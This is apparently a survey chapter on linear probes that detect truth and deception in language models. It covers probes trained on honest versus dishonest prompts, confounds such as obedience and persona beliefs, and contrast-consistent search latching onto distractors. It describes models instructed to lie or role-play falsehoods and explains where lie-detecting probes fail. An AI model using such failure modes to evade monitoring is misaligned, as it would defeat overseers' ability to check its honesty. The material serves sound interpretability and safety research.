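Some deception probes are trained on labels that record only which prompt the model was given. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed the same factual statements after an honest and a dishonest prompt and trained probes to tell which prompt preceded each statement. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes would not see whether it was true. They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, statements, layer and choice of tokens, and tested them on samples from three deception datasets. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

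| Factor | Variation explained, Gemma-2-9B | Variation explained, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The experiment doesn't test whether the choice of false statements matters for a truth direction, because each statement appears on both sides of the comparison and its contribution largely cancels. The foil in this design is the dishonest prompt, so changing the prompts changes the foil, and the result is strong evidence that the foil matters. The percentages depend on how widely each factor varied, and the prompts varied a great deal, from white lies to forged evidence.

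Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, but the probes could be detecting any difference between the prompts, including wording or topic. The probe trained on the standard pair of prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, scored 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. A probe trained on a pair that contrasts inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods scored 0.697. Across ten datasets, probes from the standard pair averaged 0.689 and probes from the best pair for each dataset averaged 0.797, though the researchers picked the best pairs after seeing the results.

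In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, but the model answers truthfully about a known software fault. This example belongs in the cell for true answers that disobey. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it may count telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A direction of the form 2(*o* + *p*) would do the same, because it has no truth component.

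How well a label for the prompt can stand in for a label for lying depends on how obedient the model is. If each question appears once after each prompt, *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives the share of cases in which the two labels agree as

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where each *d* is the share of false answers after that prompt. When γ is 1, the labels are identical. When it is 0.5, the prompt says nothing about whether the answer is false. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long and colleagues asked models to judge affirmative statements after a truthful and a deceptive prompt, and their results allow us to calculate γ.

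| Model | Correct after truthful prompt | Correct after deceptive prompt | Agreement γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 0.52 |

Mistral rarely followed the instruction to lie. A probe that perfectly recognised the deceptive prompt would flag nearly all of Mistral's answers after that prompt, and 92% of the flagged answers would be true. A model that follows the instruction more often leaves few answers that go against it, and those answers are needed to test whether a probe detects lying or only the prompt. In the ally and rival game, the experimenter could run this test for only two of five wordings. Probes trained to recognise the deceptive instruction scored 0.607 and 0.080 at detecting whether the model had followed it.

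### Flipped labels and shifted features

Long and colleagues also trained separate probes for truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. They labeled each statement with the answer the prompt called for, so a true statement under the deceptive prompt was labeled "False". In Llama-3.1-8B, the method of Bürger and colleagues reached accuracies of up to 84% for the truthful prompt, 86% for the neutral one and 80% for the deceptive one. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual information and changes only its choice of answer in later layers.

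The accuracies support the first half of that claim. Reversing every label reverses the signs of a linear probe's weights and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so a probe that predicts the prescribed lie can also predict the truth. For the same reason, the accuracies can't show whether the truth direction flips. To find out, researchers would have to apply the probe trained under the truthful prompt to activations from the deceptive one.

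A second analysis used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment. In Llama, the average features under truthful and neutral prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Between truthful and deceptive prompts, the similarity dropped sharply from about layer 10 to layer 16. Long and colleagues interpret this as a reorientation of the model's representation of truth. But they averaged over whole datasets, mixing true and false statements, and used the same statements under every prompt. Any fixed contribution from a statement's truth therefore cancels, leaving only the effect of the prompt. The features they identify may be good markers of an instruction to lie, but this comparison doesn't show that they are related to falsehood.

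### Role-play and the missing cells

A model can give false answers without being told to lie if it is prompted to play a persona. Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models 15 personas who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. They collected 8,916 answers and paired each persona's false answer with the true one that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant.

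In this form, the prompt alone reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The team therefore built a second version in which both answers follow the persona prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist says in one copy that the government faked the Moon landing and in the other that the landing was real. The true answer is out of character, so the model would be unlikely to give it.

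The table compares some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column shows results from the study's formatting test, in which the true answer breaks the instruction.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and translation statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest and dishonest prompts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
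| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus answers that defy an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

With separate prompts, the first four probes look about equally good. When the answers share a prompt, two of the probes score below chance. Both were trained on data in which the system prompt differed between honest and dishonest examples. The same two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, so the drop isn't just a side effect of moving answers into a new context.

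The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include the city and translation statements, both plain and negated, which the model gives in reply to a request to state a fact. In those examples, true statements obey the request and false ones disobey it. To add true answers that disobey and false answers that obey, the team included questions with an instruction that requires the wrong answer. For example, one prompt has an instruction to always answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both "Yes", labelled true, and "No", labelled false. The false answer is also much more likely than the true one, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well.

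The added questions make up a third of the training data, so truth and obedience still agree in the other two thirds. A difference of means on this mixture would be 2(*t* + *o*/3), which includes some obedience. Logistic regression can remove more of it, because difficult examples influence it more.

The new probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since it was trained on similar conflicts. The persona results are more informative because the training data contain no personas. On Llama, the gain over the city and translation probe is modest. With the shared prompt, however, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.668 and 0.215 for the city and translation probe. The new training set also adds statements about chemical symbols, which might have helped by themselves. But a version trained without them did equally well on Llama,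 so the improvement comes from including answers that go against an instruction.

Obedience and likelihood are probably not the only features that need separating from truth. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of the study's tests for confounds (likelihood, obedience and the persona's beliefs). But it scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it was tracking. Separating truth from obedience requires examples of all four combinations of the two, and every further two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations, so researchers must work out which features matter before they can cover them all.

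## Unsupervised methods that find something other than truth

Every method described so far needs examples labeled true or false. People can't supply those labels for questions they can't answer, and a probe trained on human labels might learn what people believe rather than what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find a truth direction without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Many other features satisfy the same condition, and the method often finds one of those instead.

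### How contrast-consistent search works

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" Researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a contrast pair. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but nobody needs to know which. Other tasks use different endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

The model processes both texts, and the researchers read one activation from each, *x*⁺ for "Yes" and *x*⁻ for "No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

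$$\tilde{x}_i^+ = x_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{x}_i^- = x_i^- - \mu^-$$

A linear probe then converts each result into a probability *p* that the text is true. Its weights are the ones that minimise this loss over *n* pairs:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big)$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is 0.25 for such a probe and zero only when one text in each pair has a probability of 0. To answer a question, the researchers average *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) and count anything above 0.5 as "yes".

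A consistent probe that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, though they suggest that statements joined by "and" could show which reading is correct without labels.

They tested the method on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic labels and common-sense questions. Across five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like evidence that the probe could find truth represented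 inside a model even when the model's answers are false.

Burns and colleagues report weaknesses in that evidence. Starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the text was unusual rather than misleading. The probe's robustness also depended on where in the model it read the activations. In UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that produces the answer, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues didn't test models that lie, and they point out that the method can work only if a model actively evaluates whether the text is true.

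A simpler method did almost as well. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. It reached 70.1% without using the rule that probabilities must add up to 1.

### Why any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the question. Let *h* be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question *q*. For example, *h* could be 1 if the question begins with the word "Is". Now define a probe that gives *h* to one member of each pair and 1 − *h* to the other:

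$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

The consistency term is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The confidence term, min{*h*, 1 − *h*}², is 0 because *h* is always 0 or 1. The loss can't be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss. The averaged answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so the probe's answer to every question is the value of the feature.

The table checks this for three questions.

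| Question | Correct answer | *h* (begins with "Is") | *p* for "Yes" | *p* for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The loss is zero, but the probe gets only one answer out of three right. A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come close. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the probe for "Is" has a loss of 0.0001 per pair. A probe that answers every question correctly with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a hundred times as high.

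A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Farquhar and colleagues first correct a flaw in the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Because of this flaw, a probe that had to give every text the same probability would do best with 0.4 rather than 0.5. The corrected term also includes 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) in the minimum. With this correction, a trained probe's answers to any chosen questions can be reversed without changing the loss. For example, if a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. Changing the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the answer from yes to no but leaves both terms the same.

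These theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't prove that training finds them or that a linear probe can represent them. When the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can fit almost any split of the pairs, though most of those splits would fail on new questions. The feature the method finds on real data therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

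### What the pairs leave open

Without labels, a contrast pair determines which two texts to compare but not which one belongs in the foil. With *n* pairs, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose the foil, and each corresponds to a yes-or-no feature of the questions. The foil for truth contains the false text from every pair, while the foil for the feature in the table contains the "No" text when the question begins with "Is" and the "Yes" text otherwise. The loss can be zero for both foils.

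Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using film reviews followed by a statement that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half of these texts and "Shed" to the other half. Probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, identified the sentiment well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, no better than guessing. They trained 50 probes from different random starting weights, and a substantial number distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. The first principal component also separated the texts by the added word, as did k-means, a method that sorts the differences into two clusters.

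This result is puzzling at first, because both texts in a pair end with the same random word, so it should cancel when the method compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how it can survive. Let *e* be 1 for the text that calls the review positive and −1 for the one that calls it negative. Let *r* be 1 for a review that really is positive and −1 otherwise, and let *s* be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The text is true when *e* and *r* match, so truth is the product *er*. Suppose that the model also represents the product *es*, a combination of the ending and the random word:

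$$x \approx \mu + e\,a + s\,b + er\,t + es\,c$$

If the reviews and random words are balanced, subtracting the averages removes *e a*, the effect of the ending alone. Taking the difference within a pair removes *s b*, the effect of the random word alone. What remains is

$$\tilde{x}^+ - \tilde{x}^- = 2(r\,t + s\,c)$$

If *t* and *c* are perpendicular and *r* and *s* are unrelated, the first principal component is whichever vector is longer. The method finds truth if the model represents *er* more strongly, and it finds the random word if the model represents *es* more strongly. Both products change sign when the ending changes, so both satisfy the consistency condition.

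Labels would solve this problem. Among both true and false texts, "Banana" and "Shed" are equally common with each ending, so the difference of means would leave only 2*t*. But labels don't help with a feature that always accompanies truth in the training data, such as obedience in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

The effect of the random words also varied between datasets and models. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the simpler methods still found the correct topic in Chinchilla, while contrast-consistent search sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, was less affected, although some of its probes also learned the random word.

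### A character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next tested opinions, which are more likely than "Banana" to appear in real data. After each review, they inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", choosing her opinion at random so that it carried no information about the review. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. In Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, the effect was clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

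The experiment shows that the probes had found something other than sentiment, but not that they had found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a simpler feature would produce the same result, namely whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text. In the formula above, this feature is the product *es* with Alice's opinion in place of the random word.

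In a third experiment, the task was to choose between two topics for a short text, and the prompt never gave Alice's opinion on that text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search in Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The first principal component and k-means remained accurate on both kinds of text.

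This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each text ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. After a prompt that explains how Alice answers, the true statement about what she says is the one with the wrong topic. A probe that matches her answer might therefore be tracking whether the whole sentence is true. The result also seems fragile, since T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate about companies, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the failure on any of the three models they tried.

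### Different instructions before the same questions

The fourth experiment added no distracting feature. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer, then asked whether the answer was true or false. The literal prompt began with instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. The professor prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

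In Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the first principal component and k-means. The pattern was less consistent in T5-FLAN-XXL, and in the plain T5 model the accuracy of most probes was close to chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if the methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally shouldn't change the results. They also argue that nobody has a principled way to choose the right prompt.

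The second point holds even if the first doesn't. An instruction to avoid myths might lead the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't, which should improve the probe's accuracy. Supervised directions also change with the prompt, as Poulis and colleagues found when they added a question before each statement. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how well a probe trained on labels did on new questions under each prompt. Farquhar and colleagues report their logistic regression's accuracy only on its training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can do well whether or not the model represents truth clearly.

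### Defences and attempted repairs

Before these experiments appeared, Burns (2022) argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* for continuing with unsupervised methods, because they scale better than supervised ones and might recover model beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. He also expected few features to resemble truth closely enough to pass a consistency test, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represented the model's knowledge.

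Farquhar and colleagues disagree about how many features are consistent under negation. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and any coherent set of beliefs is consistent in this way. They expect stricter consistency tests to remove distractions like "Banana" but not these simulated beliefs. They call this speculation, since their experiments cover only existing methods. One of the team suggested in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, looking instead for differences between how models internally represent truth and how they represent other features.

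In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) are more sympathetic to the method, but they found that its inventors were wrong about why it works. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with both terms of the loss and with each term alone.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
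| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Probes trained without the consistency term, which was meant to identify truth, lost little accuracy. The confidence term matters more because it pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with little variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair add up to about 1 whatever the texts mean.

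Schouten and Bloem therefore look for consistency relative to the amount of variation. One version of their method finds unit-length directions *v* that make the product (*v* · *x̃*⁺)(*v* · *x̃*⁻) as negative as possible on average, so that the two members of a pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting weights. The method also gives a ranked list of directions, each with a number for how strongly the pairs differ along it. If one number is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature.

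On a dataset about causes and effects, contrast-consistent search averaged 59% accuracy, barely better than guessing. The strongest direction in this dataset was sentiment. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choices were that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry, so the answers differed in pleasantness as well as plausibility. The second strongest direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 contrast-consistent search probes. This supports Burns's idea of listing the candidate directions. However, Schouten and Bloem recognised sentiment by reading examples, and they needed labels to confirm that the second direction tracked the right answers. People couldn't use examples to identify a feature they don't recognise, or supply labels for questions they can't answer.

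Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each pair, clustered the averages, and subtracted the means separately within each cluster. In the film-review example, one cluster would contain the "Banana" texts and another the "Shed" texts. In the first cluster, *s* is always 1, so the term *es c* becomes *e c*. This term is the same for every text with a given ending, so the subtraction removes it.

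On Mistral-7B with random words, Laurito and colleagues' method raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77%, and that of the first principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression reached 94%. They concede that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge.

The repair could also remove the truth feature. The clustering is meant to ignore truth, which is opposite in the two members of a pair and so cancels in their average. But the model may also directly represent whether the review is positive, which is the same in both members and so remains in the average. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, *r* would be constant within each cluster, and the subtraction would remove the truth feature just as it removes the random word.

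### Mathematics problems with a professor's opinion

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods used a model's own answers, and others used probes, including contrast-consistent search, the first principal component, and a probe trained with labels on an easier task, Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements.

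In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the better of two solutions to a school mathematics problem, only one of which was correct. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and added an extra feature to it in one of three ways.

| Feature added to one solution | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions that a professor gave the same answer | A drop of more than 10 percentage points |
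| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense in place of the present | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues attribute the pattern to salience, since a professor's endorsement probably stands out more in the activations than grammatical tense does. They didn't measure salience separately, so this is an interpretation, but it fits the earlier algebra, in which the longer vector dominates the result.

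Two other datasets contained competing features from the start. One consisted of political statements that fact-checkers had rated, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Nearly all the methods did well when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, their answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other dataset consisted of comments on news articles. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

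The contrast pairs here were about the right property, because one text in each pair ended by calling the claim "this statement is factually correct" true and the other ended by calling it false. Most methods still found the other feature, so stating the intended contrast in words doesn't determine which feature the probe finds.

Canavan and colleagues tried to improve the results by combining methods. They trained some probes on a weighted sum of the unsupervised loss and a supervised loss from the easier task. They also combined up to 256 directions, either random ones or principal components, weighting each by its agreement with the majority or its accuracy on the easier task. Combined principal components avoided the political feature on the fact-checked statements but didn't solve the problem with the news comments. No technique was reliable in every test. Laurito and colleagues' clustering,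 which had produced large gains with random words, didn't noticeably help with the professor's opinion.

The results for purely unsupervised probes may be worse than these figures. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, used the correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true". They also chose the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on the unmodified problems.

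### Unbalanced data and questions without an answer

Subtracting the averages depends on "Yes" being right about as often as "No". If every solution in the training data is correct, *r* is always 1, so the truth term *er t* becomes *e t* and the subtraction removes it along with the ending. As expected, Canavan and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and the first principal component did much worse when all the mathematical solutions were correct. The same argument applies when all the solutions are wrong, but in that case the probes did as well as on balanced data or better, and nobody has explained the difference.

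Unbalanced data are likely in practice, because most of what a deployed model does is harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons avoided this imbalance because its training didn't use the commands. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model. In a shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length.

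Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and opinions in between. Contrast-consistent search instead separated mathematics from politics, which is also a yes-or-no feature of the question. Other methods treated opinions like facts, and one labelled all the liberal ones correct. Canavan and colleagues admit that this mixture is unrealistic, but they are more broadly concerned that nobody would notice such a failure without labels for the real task.

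### Testing the probe on opposite statements

A probe for truth should change its answer when a statement changes to its opposite. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested for this in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired safe statements with harmful ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Some pairs differed only by the word "not". They followed each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gave four texts per pair, and used contrast-consistent search to train probes on these texts in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

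Their Contradiction Index measures how far a probe agrees with both statements or rejects both:

$$\text{CI} = p_{\text{safe}}(\text{Yes})\,p_{\text{harm}}(\text{Yes}) + p_{\text{safe}}(\text{No})\,p_{\text{harm}}(\text{No})$$

Three idealised probes show what the index can detect.

| What the probe tracks | Safe, "Yes" | Safe, "No" | Harmful, "Yes" | Harmful, "No" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
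| A feature that differs between the two statements | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A feature that they share, such as their topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two probes both have perfect loss, but their index values differ. The index would therefore detect a probe that had learned the topic of the question. A companion measure, Polar Consistency, compares agreement with one statement to rejection of the other. It is zero for both the first and third probes, so it means little without the index.

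To check whether the probes responded to the meaning of "not", Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word with the meaningless "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.322 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by only 0.073. The word "not" was almost equally common in safe and harmful statements, so its presence alone couldn't have separated them. The probes that worked apparently responded to how negation changes a statement's meaning.

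However, many probes didn't separate safe from harmful statements well. Accuracy reached 75% at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, and at 1.6% of the layers in smaller ones. Even at the layers that reached 75% in the larger models, the median index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that tracks nothing. Instruction-trained models generally had higher accuracy and a lower index.

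Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the scores as a model's beliefs about harmful claims, but an index of zero doesn't show which feature the probe detects. The safe statements are also kinder, more socially acceptable and usually truer than the harmful ones, and a probe for any of these properties could produce an index of zero. The index is also the same if the probe favours every harmful statement over its safe partner. Separating truth from harmfulness would require pairs that include kind falsehoods and unpleasant truths.

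## Whether one truth direction serves every dataset

A direction found with one set of false examples can include features that belong only to that set. Some researchers argue that a model still has a single truth direction for all subjects, while others argue that each kind of task has its own. The dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence: that a direction found on one dataset works on others, that some direction works on all of them, and that the model relies on such a direction when it answers.

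### Transfer between topics

The early evidence for a universal direction came from transfer tests. Marks and Tegmark tested each of their probes on all their other datasets. Three of these were adapted from other researchers and contained looser statements, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." Probes transferred better in larger models. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish translations, with all three training methods. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the axes separating true from false often, but not always, line up between datasets.

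Probes can transfer well to a distant topic but fail on a closely related one. Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of the "larger than" statements, and it got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the number words that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false. On the same transfer, the published probes on activations scored 7% in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe was hardly better than the wording classifier, although a probe trained on both sets classified statements about Spanish words almost perfectly.

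Perfect transfer can also come from a shared flaw in the false examples. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper warns that the probes may have learned a surface structure common to all three. The scores fit that explanation, since transfer from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, where a model has done little of the processing needed to tell true statements from false ones.

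### A probe trained on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, looked for a universal direction by training on as many datasets as they could collect, 41 in all, and testing on eight others. (A hyperplane is the flat boundary between "true" and "false" that a linear probe defines.) The test tasks were finishing a story or sentence, answering quiz questions and summarising articles, none of which occurred in the training data. The table gives accuracies for Llama 2-7B-chat.

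| Method | TruthfulQA | Eight test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained on TruthfulQA | 82% | 54% |
| Difference of means trained on TruthfulQA | 77% | 51% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63% | 63% |
| Logistic regression trained on 41 datasets | – | 69% |
| Difference of means trained on 41 datasets | – | 70% |

The probes trained on common misconceptions performed close to chance on other datasets, but training on more varied data recovered most of the lost accuracy. In Mistral-7B, a difference-of-means probe trained on many datasets reached 77% accuracy. Adding more tasks raised accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

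The choice of false examples complicates this result. Where a dataset had no wrong answers, Liu and colleagues mostly asked GPT models to write convincing ones. In those datasets, a probe could partly succeed by distinguishing machine-written text from the original answers, and this would work across tasks. The false summaries in one news dataset also seem to have had distinctive features, since logistic regression reached 64% accuracy after training on other tasks and 90% once the training data included summaries from the same dataset.

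The hyperplane also spans many places in the model instead of one, because the probe joins the outputs of many attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, into one long list. The team chose the one or two heads that worked best for each training dataset, so the probe could rely on different heads for different datasets. They left open whether the vector affects what the model does.

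### Judging a statement and judging the model's own answer

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim against a universal truth direction, using a different kind of test. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers, and trained probes to predict which were correct.

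The false examples here are the model's own mistakes. When Marks and Tegmark gave a model "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", they expected it to have the information needed to classify the claim as false. A model may lack that information about its own mistakes, and if it represents a mistake as true, as with implanted false facts, a truth direction may also score it as true. To predict such errors, a probe needs something else, such as a sign of uncertainty, and that sign may differ between an error in a word problem and a half-remembered name. Marks and Tegmark's narrow definition of truth doesn't cover predicting a model's errors. Probes for mistakes can therefore transfer poorly even if probes for statements transfer well.

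In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but biology and mathematics did not show the same transfer. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal, though a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, well short of 90. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.2 would suggest that two probes have something in common.

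The team also trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the remaining weights overlapped by less than 15%. This is weaker evidence for separate truth directions than it looks, because such a penalty tends to keep one of several similar features more or less arbitrarily, so two probes can keep different features that carry the same information.

Their most direct test tried to rebuild each task's direction from the other six. They restricted the probe to a weighted sum

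$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\,\theta_i$$

and chose the weights α using labelled answers from the target task. The result did worse than a probe trained freely on that task, so the six directions together don't contain the best direction for the seventh. They could still contain a weaker one that all seven tasks share.

However, a single probe that Azizian and colleagues trained on all seven tasks scored only slightly below the probes trained on each task separately, so one direction did serve every dataset in the study. The single probe also scored about the same as the plain sum of the separate probes. They take this as a sign that the separate probes' directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere when added. But directions that point the same way reinforce each other, so the sum would also work if the tasks shared a direction.

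### Correct answers to multiple-choice questions

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, returned to researcher-supplied answers. They appended each answer option to its multiple-choice question and subtracted the average activation of the wrong options from that of the right one. In all five models tested, fifty questions were enough to find a direction that selected answers more accurately than the model's own probabilities did.

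They also tried using the question with no answer as the foil. This gave a much more consistent direction, but it captured the difference between having an answer and having none, so it was nearly useless for identifying correct answers. On school science questions in Gemma-2-2B, it identified the right option 28% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 67% for the direction found against wrong answers.

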